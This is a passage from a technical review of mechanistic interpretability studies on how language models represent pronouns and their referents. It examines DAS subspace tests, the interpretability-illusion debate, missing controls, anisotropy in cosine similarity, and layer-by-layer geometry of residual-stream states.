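A high IIA shows that a set of directions is sufficient to change the answer, but not that each hypothesis has its own directions. To test that, the researchers froze the rotation they had learned for each hypothesis and tried it on all three sets. Averaging the published scores over the six models gives:

| Rotation | Set that isolates binding | Set that isolates recency | Set that isolates stereotype |
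|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Stereotype | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Recency | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The recency rotation clearly behaved differently from the other two. It did best on its own set in all six models, while the binding rotation didn't come first on its own set in any. The binding and stereotype rotations had similar scores everywhere, and the researchers conclude that they "behave as one overlapping subspace".

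This weakens the paper's main claim of three separable subspaces, since the transfer test supports two at most. The test also doesn't show that binding and stereotype share directions, because two rotations can have similar scores without overlapping, especially if they come from different layers. The text and tables give different best layers for OLMo 2 7B and some other models, so it is hard to tell how far apart the mechanisms are. A more direct test would measure the angles between the two subspaces at one layer, or swap one while holding the other fixed.

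It is uncertain even whether recency has a distinct direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the frozen recency rotation scored 0.99 on its own set but 0.00 on the set that isolates the stereotype, while a new recency rotation trained on that second set scored 1.00 on it. If both rotations had captured a general record of the latest pronoun, the frozen one should have worked on the second set too. The labels may explain the difference. In the published examples, the recency prediction comes from the base text in the first set and from the source text in the second, so a rotation that learned to preserve the base's pronoun would fail when it had to bring in the source's.

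### What the 91–99.5 percent measures

The researchers report that a mixture of the three mechanisms accounts for 91 to 99.5 percent of model behaviour. It resembles the formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted for lists of entities. If binding predicts pronoun g, recency r and the stereotype s, the score of pronoun a is

score(a) = w_G [a = g] + w_R(r) [a = r] + w_S(s) [a = s]

where the square brackets are again 1 or 0. Recency and stereotype have a separate weight for each pronoun, so there are seven weights in total. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

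The percentages are Jensen–Shannon similarities, which measure how close the formula's predicted probabilities are to the model's, with 1 for a perfect match. They are not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly, and a poor formula can still score high. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and the other two pronouns 0.2 each, a formula that always gives each pronoun one third scores about 0.95. The published comparison doesn't include this baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 0.915 to 0.995 similarity depends on the three mechanisms.

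The comparison includes simpler versions of the formula, and many score nearly as well as the full one. Removing binding raised the score from 0.970 to 0.974 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.953 to 0.975 in OLMo 2 13B. The researchers suggest that binding can add noise, but the full formula could always match the simpler one by setting the binding weight to 0, so its lower score must come from the fitting procedure or from testing on different data. In most models, removing both recency and stereotype lowered the score more than removing binding did, down to 0.700 in Qwen2.5 7B, so these two seem to contribute more than binding.

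The mixture also isn't evidence for the subspaces that DAS found, because the researchers collected the probabilities by replacing the whole state at the answer position, without using any of the learned rotations. This let them include the four largest models, for which the DAS search required too much compute.

### Two copying routes

The researchers also looked for the attention heads that bring the pronoun to the answer position. They distinguished a concept-level route, which retrieves an occupation together with its pronoun, from a token-level route, which repeats a pronoun as a word.

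To find heads on the concept-level route, the researchers used pairs of texts with the technician and the customer in opposite orders. They copied one head's output at the last token from one text to the other and measured how much the probability of the technician's pronoun rose. They then zeroed the outputs of the most effective heads on 50 new examples. Zeroing 11 heads in OLMo 2 1B reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, and zeroing 29 in Qwen2.5 7B reduced it from 0.88 to 0.30. Zeroing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.07 in any model. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, since zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy by only 0.04, the same as zeroing random heads.

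The token-level route was less localised. The researchers had to remove 72 heads to lower accuracy in OLMo 2 1B from 0.80 to 0.44, and removing 72 random heads instead lowered it by 0.22. Removing heads raised accuracy in two models, from 0.48 to 0.76 in Llama 3.1 8B (21 heads) and from 0.46 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5 7B (one head). The researchers infer that the two routes compete, and that blocking the token-level route lets the model choose the correct pronoun.

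This explanation is plausible, but the examples don't separate it from the alternatives. In the published text for the token-level test, the technician's pronoun is also the latest one, so a model could choose it by either route. The paper also proposes that binding and stereotype share the concept-level route, which would explain why their rotations behave alike. But in the published text for that route, the technician is "he", which most of the models also prefer for technicians without any context. A head that followed the stereotype would therefore pass the same test as one that read the pronoun from the text.

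### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

In any DAS experiment, the swap may produce the predicted output in a way the model never does by itself, because training selects any directions that produce that output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Their toy network has one input x, three hidden numbers (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and an output of 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

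Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The source has a higher value along this direction because its h₁ is higher, but the swap adds the difference equally to h₁ and h₂. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap scores perfectly on IIA, although h₃, the only hidden number that normally affects the output, hasn't changed.

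Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. Using DAS, they found a direction inside the MLP of layer 8 that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, swapping the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. Swapping everything inside the MLP slightly increased the preference, which would be strange if one direction in it normally carried the information.

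Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about distributed representations. They apply the same test to h₃, the direction in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. After they remove the part that doesn't affect the output, a swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so h₃ would also fail the test.

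This counterexample holds only if the remaining part of the direction keeps its length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale such parts to length 1 before swapping, which makes the output 5 again, so h₃ passes. But the illusory direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way. So the test doesn't separate the two directions in the toy network with or without rescaling, though it did separate the MLP from the residual stream in GPT-2.

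The reply also criticises the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a large shift from one component matters even if it takes several components to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on recalling facts, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others. This criticism is fair but doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates.

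The two groups agree about the residual stream, where both used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names. Swapping that direction changed the answer 74.8 percent of the time for Makelov and colleagues and about 70 percent for Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem because everything the earlier layers have computed at that position has to pass through the stream. A swap inside an MLP, by contrast, can add a second route alongside the normal one.

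### Later work and the missing controls

The Alpaca study had already shown why DAS needs controls. Replacing the trained rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best positions. On a model with random weights, which couldn't do the task, trained rotations still reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.66). Their IIA fell to 0 when Wu and colleagues changed the inputs or instructions, whereas the rotations for Alpaca kept working.

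In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, including choosing between "he" and "she". As a control, they also trained DAS to make the model produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, this measures how well the method can force arbitrary outputs. On Pythia-6.9B, DAS had an average effect of 9.95 on the log odds, compared with 3.42 for directions from linear probes. After subtracting the effect on the arbitrary words, DAS scored 2.48 and probes 3.79. Much of the advantage of DAS thus came from its ability to force outputs rather than from finding better directions.

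Curved maps are much more likely than rotations to score well on a model that hasn't learned the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used them to reach an IIA of 100 percent on the names task in language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. The pronoun study used rotations, which are linear, so this result is mostly reassuring for it.

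Rotations can still produce unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural states fill a circle, combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a point well outside it. They found such shifts in practice with both Boundless DAS and the method Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding IDs. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that natural states leave inactive. Adding a term to the training objective kept the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of Boundless DAS.

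The pronoun study has some protection against these problems. The researchers changed the residual stream, not the inside of an MLP, and tested each rotation on the 20 percent of items held out from training. They don't mention holding out any occupations or sentence templates, though, so this check is weaker than a test on new names and templates. Many of the rotations failed on other sets in the transfer test, which shows that they can't force any answer on any text. The head removals provide evidence that doesn't depend on a learned rotation, and they were compared with a random baseline.

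The pronoun study reports no results for random rotations, models with random weights or arbitrary answer words. These controls matter because a rotation for Llama 3.1 8B contains about 16.8 million numbers, while each set has only 11,520 training items. The "dog" and "give" test would be easy to adapt by adding a third word for "they". If DAS could produce those words almost as reliably as the pronouns, the study's accuracies would be weak evidence that the model itself uses the directions DAS found.

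## Whether layers move pronouns toward their referents

Because attention heads can write rotated copies of what they read, results from probes and interventions don't show whether successive layers move "she" closer to "Mary". To test that, researchers have to record the state at "she" in every layer and measure its similarity to a vector that stands for Mary, using the full activation space rather than a two-dimensional plot. The answer also depends on which vector and similarity measure they choose.

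### Choosing a target

The simplest target is the state at "Mary" in the same layer. That state also changes with depth, so its similarity to the state at "she" can rise even if the state at "she" stays the same. Suppose the state at "she" is (1, 1) in two successive layers, while the state at "Mary" goes from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.95, although only the state at "Mary" has changed. The similarity can also rise because a layer adds a similar vector at every position.

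With a fixed target, such as the state at "Mary" in layer 10, any change in similarity must come from the pronoun's state. But states in nearby layers tend to be similar whatever the word, so the similarity would probably peak around layer 10 for unrelated words too. The last layer is a poor target because the state at "Mary" there serves to predict the next word, such as "phoned".

Averaging the states at several mentions of Mary, as in the clustering studies, gives a target that depends less on the words around any one mention. This requires text that names her several times, and the average has to leave out the pronoun.

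Comparing two texts avoids several of these problems. If they are the same up to and including "Mary", the causal mask keeps a decoder's states at "Mary" identical, so any difference in similarity must come from the pronoun's state.

### A few very large coordinates

Anisotropy makes raw similarities hard to interpret. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, describe it as states concentrating in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. If states pointed in random directions, their cosines would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) uses such random vectors as a baseline. By that standard, an average cosine of 0.1 would be high. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, the average for random pairs of tokens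 is 0.885.

Most of that figure comes from three of the 768 coordinates, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite*. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

Averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs shows how much each coordinate contributes. The three largest accounted for 97 percent of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer. In XLNet's 11th layer, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent. Such coordinates also largely determine which pairs look most similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three from GPT-2, cosines over the remaining 765 explained only 23 percent of the variation in the original cosines. The large coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which have little to do with reference.

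Newer models differ greatly in their extreme activations. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B. In the last layers of eight models, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found between 4 and 38 coordinates that were extreme for at least half of all inputs. Most of them were not extreme in earlier layers. A similarity curve can therefore bend at the last layer just because different coordinates dominate the cosine there.

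It is less clear whether the large coordinates matter to the model. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. But when Macocco and colleagues zeroed 12 coordinates in the last layer of Llama 3 8B, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 49.2 to 41.8 percent. In most of their models these coordinates made common words such as "the" more likely, so in a study of pronouns, a measure of closeness to Mary could mostly reflect how common the next word is. Bernas and colleagues review evidence that anisotropy may even help models generalise, so it isn't simply a defect to remove.

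Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections. Standardisation rescales each coordinate using its mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i over many tokens in the same layer:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Another method subtracts the mean and removes the top few principal components, and a third replaces the numbers in each state with their ranks. Similarities between words matched people's ratings best after standardisation. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in GPT-2's last layer, because the coordinates that are far from zero there also vary a lot.

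### The preference score

To compare the antecedent with a competitor, researchers can calculate a preference score:

preference = similarity of "she" to its antecedent − similarity of "she" to a competitor

The competitor needs to match the antecedent in gender and number. The nouns also need to swap roles, because the pronoun may always be closer to the subject or to the nearer noun. Verbs such as "frighten" and "fear" make this possible. After "Mary frightened Ruth because she", readers expect "she" to mean Mary, but after "Mary feared Ruth because she" they expect it to mean Ruth. Here are some invented similarities:

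| Text | "She" and "Mary" | "She" and "Ruth" | Preference for the expected referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary frightened Ruth because she | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
| Mary feared Ruth because she | 0.57 | 0.67 | +0.10 |

In both texts, the vector for "she" is closer to the vector for "Ruth", perhaps only because "Ruth" is nearer in the text. The preference for the correct referent, averaged over the two texts, is +0.02, and this is the part that depends on whom "she" refers to. The second text alone would have made it seem five times as large.

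A large coordinate shared by every state can still shrink the score. Let the states at "Mary", "Ruth" and "she" be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity of "she" is 0.8 to "Mary" and 0.6 to "Ruth", so the preference for Mary is 0.2. If every state gains an extra coordinate of 3, the similarities become 0.98 and 0.96, and the preference drops to 0.02 even though the first two coordinates are unchanged. Large coordinates can therefore produce an apparent decline in late layers, so researchers should calculate the score with and without standardisation.

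### A small effect for one noun at a time

The most direct published test of pronouns in decoders is in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2020), which used verbs like "frighten" and "fear" that linguists call implicit causality verbs. In a 2011 experiment, Evelyn Ferstl and colleagues asked people to continue sentences such as "Kate accused Bill because". They scored each verb from 100, if every continuation was about the subject, to −100, if every continuation was about the object. "Amused" scored 67 and "applauded" −84.

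Davis and van Schijndel combined each of 246 of these verbs with 28 pairs of nouns of the same gender, which gave 6,888 texts such as "The mother amused the girl because she". In each layer, they calculated Pearson's correlation between the state at the pronoun and the state at each noun, which is the cosine after subtracting each state's mean from its entries. If the model's states reflect the bias, "she" should be more similar to "mother" and less similar to "girl" after "amused" than after "applauded".

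They also measured behaviour, using texts with one man and one woman. There, "he" or "she" shows which noun the model expects the pronoun to refer to. The results didn't match:

| Model | Similarity between states | Prediction of the pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Effect for subjects only, layers 15 to 47 of 48 | Effect for both subjects and objects |
| TransformerXL | Effect for objects only, layers 12 to 18 | Effect for subjects only |
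| 25 LSTMs | No effect | No reliable effect |

The effects on similarity were statistically significant but small. TransformerXL's states showed the bias only for objects, while its predictions showed it only for subjects. This mismatch is a particular problem for using similarity to measure which referent a model prefers.

The GPT-2 XL result is more informative than the TransformerXL result because of the causal mask. "The mother" comes before the verb, so the state at "mother" is the same whether the next word is "amused" or "applauded". Any change in similarity must therefore come from the state at "she". "The girl" comes after the verb, so its state can depend on which verb was used. The effect in TransformerXL could therefore come from a change at "girl", with no change at "she". A change at "girl" could also hide a real effect for objects in GPT-2 XL.

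Even the result for subjects is a difference between verbs in the same layer, so it doesn't show that similarity grows steadily from layer to layer.

A second experiment suggests that similarity can be weak in late layers even when grammar leaves no doubt about which noun is right. In "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who was", only "chef" agrees with "was". In earlier layers of both transformers, the state at the verb was more similar to the noun it agreed with, but this pattern disappeared in the final layers. Davis and van Schijndel conclude that the models discard the information.

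Timkey and van Schijndel propose instead that large coordinates hide the missing effects. After standardisation, late layers matched people's ratings of word similarity about as well as middle layers did. But they tested the meanings of individual words, not pronouns or agreement, so we still don't know whether standardisation would restore those effects.

### Other tests by layer

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), an early study of bidirectional language models, found the opposite pattern, with pronouns matching their antecedents best near the top layers. The study first subtracted the average vector of the surrounding phrase from the pronoun's vector, because local grammar otherwise dominated the similarities. It then picked the most similar earlier noun with the same grammatical number. Accuracy peaked between 52 and 57 percent and fell by only 2 to 3 points when the candidates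 included nouns of either number. However, the candidates could still differ in gender, position and grammatical role.

More recent work has often measured models' behaviour. *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021) extended the research on implicit causality to other languages. English and Chinese models showed the expected bias, while Spanish and Italian models showed little or none. These results are based on the models' predictions, so they don't show how the internal states changed.

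Schulz, in *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, a conference abstract from 2026, returned to similarity by layer. In "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home", English speakers tend to take "he" to be the pilot. French speakers tend to choose the engineer in the equivalent French sentence. Schulz used 16 such items in each language, with BERT for English and CamemBERT for French. For each layer, she subtracted the pronoun's cosine with the subject from its cosine with the object and correlated the result with how often people chose the object:

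| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.43 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.05 |

The high correlations in layers 9 to 11 are encouraging, but the correlation does not rise steadily in the layers before them. It also combines two languages and two models. If CamemBERT placed pronouns closer to objects than BERT did in some layer, that difference alone could produce a high correlation, even if neither model distinguished one item from another. Correlations within each language would be better evidence. Both models are encoders, so the nouns' states can also change in response to the pronoun.

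*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) gives some idea of the order in which information moves through encoders. It used pairs of sentences in which a small change in context changes the pronoun's referent. The researchers replaced one token's state in one layer with the corresponding state from the other sentence and measured the effect on the model's output. Swapping the masked pronoun's state had an effect from layer 6, while swapping the candidate nouns' states had an effect only from layer 9. The effect of swapping the context words began to fade at about the same depth. This is evidence that the relevant information left the context words and reached the pronoun before it reached the nouns. It also means that the nouns' states change partway through, which makes them unreliable as targets. The pattern appeared in larger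 models but not in the smaller RoBERTa models.

### A straight path admits no new competitors

"Moving toward" suggests a path as well as a closer final position. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) provide tools for describing that path in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*. They followed the last token of each of 1,024 passages, all 256 tokens long, through six models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The target for each passage was the token's state after the last layer, which they call its endpoint. The endpoints of the other 1,023 passages served as alternatives. At a given layer, an alternative is a competitor if it is closer to the token's current state than the token's own endpoint is.

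In all six models, each representation was closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative from the first layer measured, by both cosine and Euclidean distance. But in five of the models, hundreds of alternatives were closer in Euclidean distance through much of the network. Being closer to the right target than to the average one is a weak result, because "she" could be closer to "Mary" than to the average woman's name while dozens of other names were closer still.

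Small changes in cosine can matter a great deal in this setting. If the alternatives pointed in random directions in D dimensions, the share of competitors would be roughly

1 − Φ(√D × a)

where a is the state's cosine with its own endpoint and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,023 alternatives, this gives:

| Cosine with own endpoint | Share of alternatives that are closer | Expected number |
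|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | 267 |
| 0.03 | 2.7% | 28 |
| 0.05 | 0.07% | 0.7 |

An increase of 0.04 is enough to eliminate nearly all the competitors, which is a reason not to dismiss the small effects in GPT-2 XL. But real endpoints are not random. In five of the six models, a uniform distribution predicted the number of competitors worse than the other four distributions Mudarisov and colleagues tried.

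They also prove that a state moving in a straight line toward its endpoint can lose competitors but never gain any. Let x be the current state, y its own endpoint and z an alternative, and define the margin

m(x) = |x − z|² − |x − y|² = 2x · (y − z) + |z|² − |y|²

The alternative is a competitor when m is negative. The |x|² terms cancel, so m changes at a constant rate as x moves along a straight line. When x reaches y, m equals |y − z|², which can't be negative. So once m has reached zero, it can't become negative on the way to y. The proof for cosine similarity is almost the same, with y and z scaled to length 1. If an alternative becomes a competitor partway through, then x didn't move in a straight line to y.

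By cosine distance, new competitors appeared even in layers where their total number was falling. This was most persistent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. By Euclidean distance, few new competitors appeared over most of the network. If states don't move straight toward their own final state, which they are certain to reach, there is little reason to expect them to move straight toward the state at another word.

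### Alignment without approach

Distance can also stay the same while the direction improves. Let R be the length of the target, s the current state's length divided by R, and c the cosine between them. Then

distance² / R² = s² + 1 − 2sc

If the length ratio is twice the cosine, so that s = 2c, the right-hand side becomes 4c² + 1 − 4c² = 1. The cosine could then rise from 0.1 to 0.45 and the length ratio from 0.2 to 0.9 while the distance stayed exactly R. Mudarisov and colleagues found plateaus like this in the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, where the direction improved but the distance hardly changed.

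A pronoun study with a fixed target from a late layer would probably show the same effect, because states usually get longer with depth. If the target comes from the same layer as the pronoun, s may stay near 1, and the formula then becomes 2(1 − c). In that case distance divided by R agrees with cosine, although raw distance may not.

### Adapting the test to antecedents

The test is harder to pass and more informative when the target is an antecedent rather than the state's own endpoint, because only the endpoint guarantees that the number of competitors falls to zero in the last layer.

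Pairs of the earlier texts about Mary and Ruth would work well here. The texts in each pair differ only in the last phrase ("At home, she" or "At work, she"), so any difference in the preference score must come from the pronoun.

To count competitors, researchers would choose one vector for Mary, such as the average of her name mentions in a middle layer, and do the same for Ruth and for women in other texts. They would add the average difference between pronouns and names to each vector, then count how many women's vectors were closer to "she" than Mary's was. They would use the same vectors for every layer, because the proof about straight paths doesn't apply if the targets change between layers.

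The test needs to count Ruth separately from women in other texts, who may be farther from "she" just because those texts have different topics. It also needs all four versions of the text, since some names may be closer to "she" no matter whom it refers to. Word identity matters early in a model. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36 percent of alternatives that ended in the same token were competitors by cosine distance, compared with 6 percent of those that ended in a different token.

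### Senses that separate and partly reconverge

If "she" means Mary in one text and Ruth in another, the model has to represent the same word differently. Words with several senses pose a similar problem, and researchers have followed these through current decoders. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the states at words such as "bank" and "mouse" in pairs of contexts. For words with unrelated senses, the typical cosine distance between the two states rose and then fell:

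| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Meanwhile, the next-word predictions the researchers derived from these states kept diverging and differed most in the late layers. Two states can therefore move closer together without producing more similar predictions. Similarly, a pronoun's preference score could fall in late layers even if the difference between Mary and Ruth still affected the output.

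The evidence that the distances reflect word senses is weaker. In one example, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank". A decoder's state at "bank" can't reflect "river", so the distance in that pair must come from the words before "bank". But in "The cat chased the mouse", the clue comes first. As a control, the researchers reordered sentences, as in "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances, with a median of 0.22 in the middle layers of Llama. But the reordered sentences share all their words, while the pairs with different senses share few, so this control doesn't isolate the sense either.

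Scott and colleagues also swapped states between contexts. When they did this in late layers, about 95 percent of the ten most likely next words matched the context that supplied the state. They interpret this as causal evidence that late states still carry the difference in sense. The match is less surprising than it sounds, because a decoder computes its next-word prediction from the last state at that position. Swapping that state has to swap the prediction, whatever distinguishes the two contexts.

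The fall in distance could also be a simple artefact of the researchers' use of raw cosine, since new large coordinates in the last layers would make any two states look more similar. They note that anisotropy in decoders tends to peak in the middle layers, which should have made the senses look closer there, yet they were farther apart. This is a reasonable argument that the middle peak in distance is real, but it doesn't rule out an artefact in the last layers.

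### What each layer changes

Most of what happens to a pronoun's state may have little to do with its antecedent. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) tried to predict a token's state in the next layer from its current state alone. For each state, Yoo fitted a simple map that took its nearest neighbours from one layer to the next. In the models tested, the real update pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted one.

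The remainder affected the output more than its size suggests. When the model continued from the predicted state, larger prediction errors went with larger changes in the output, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. This remainder could include an antecedent's contribution. If so, the pronoun's overall path would mostly show changes that depend on "she" alone, and a similarity measure that gives equal weight to the whole state would hardly reflect Mary's contribution.

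Attention may still do a lot even when the current state gives a good prediction. By the middle layers, the state at "she" already contains information from earlier tokens. Its nearest neighbours probably come from similar contexts, where attention would add similar vectors, so the fitted map can capture part of what attention does. The remainder therefore isn't simply what attention adds. Yoo found the same division in Mamba models, which have no attention. The transformers he tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

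Layers in larger models also partly reverse the previous layer's changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the contributions of successive layers and found an average of about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Contributions from layers farther apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

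A rough calculation shows how far this is from steady movement. Suppose a state takes 32 steps of length 1, each with a cosine of −0.2 to the one before and at right angles to all the others. The squared distance it covers is

32 + 2 × 31 × (−0.2) = 19.6

so it ends up only 4.4 from where it started. Steps in unrelated directions would have taken it 5.7, and a straight line 32. Real steps differ in length and sometimes reinforce each other, but a path like this can hardly be a steady approach to anything.

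In Llama 3.1 8B, the reversals were especially frequent at numbers, dates, punctuation, and words such as "I", "you" and "your". Patrawala and colleagues suggest that they occur most where a token's interpretation depends on context, which would include anaphors. The GPT-2 family showed no reversals, so a pronoun's path may be smoother in GPT-2 XL than in a current model.

### Movement or next-word prediction

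The best evidence for movement is that GPT-2 XL's state at "she" was more similar to its state at the subject when the verb made the subject the likelier referent. The subject was the same in both conditions, and the other candidate referent had the same gender. But a decoder is trained to predict the next word, so its states at two words could also become similar because it predicts similar words after both.

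If this account is right, pronouns should be closer to subjects whoever they refer to. "The mother" and "she" are both likely to come before a verb, while "the girl" in object position is more likely to come before "because" or a full stop. Comparing verbs removes a constant preference for subjects, but not every effect of the next word. The model may predict "was" after "amused the girl because she" and "had" after "applauded the girl because she". Since "was" is also common after "The mother", "she" would then be closer to "mother" with "amused" than with "applauded", even if the state contained nothing about who was meant.

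Other evidence shows that prediction does shape the geometry of states. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each model, Guda looked at how states varied around the direction that the output matrix assigns to the predicted token. A narrow region near that direction grouped related prompts together. On prompts with one-word answers, this region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands.

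Disrupting the part of the state outside the narrow region still damaged generation, however. Disrupting the directions that varied most in the region changed the output immediately, while disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later. So a state holds more than the next word, and it could also hold an index or a description of Mary. Guda didn't test pronouns, so his results don't show that it does.

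The transformer architecture makes the rival account more plausible in the last layer. When a head at a later word attends to "she", it reads the state that entered the head's own layer, so no head reads the last layer's output. The model uses that output only to predict the word after "she", and training does not reward keeping the referent there unless it helps with that prediction. This could explain why the match with people's choices vanished in the last layer of BERT and CamemBERT, whose last states are used to predict the word at the same position. It also means that a low preference score in the last layer is not evidence against movement in the middle layers, where later words can still use the result.

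The two accounts predict different results when the next word is the same for both referents. Researchers could select texts in which a decoder gives almost the same next-word probabilities after "she" whether it means Mary or Ruth, and calculate standardised preference scores in the middle layers. If the scores still favoured the right woman, next-word prediction couldn't easily explain the preference. They could then shift the state at "she" from the direction of "Mary" to that of "Ruth", with random shifts of the same length as a control, and ask the model who was at home. If the answer didn't change, the similarity might play no part in how the model interprets the pronoun.
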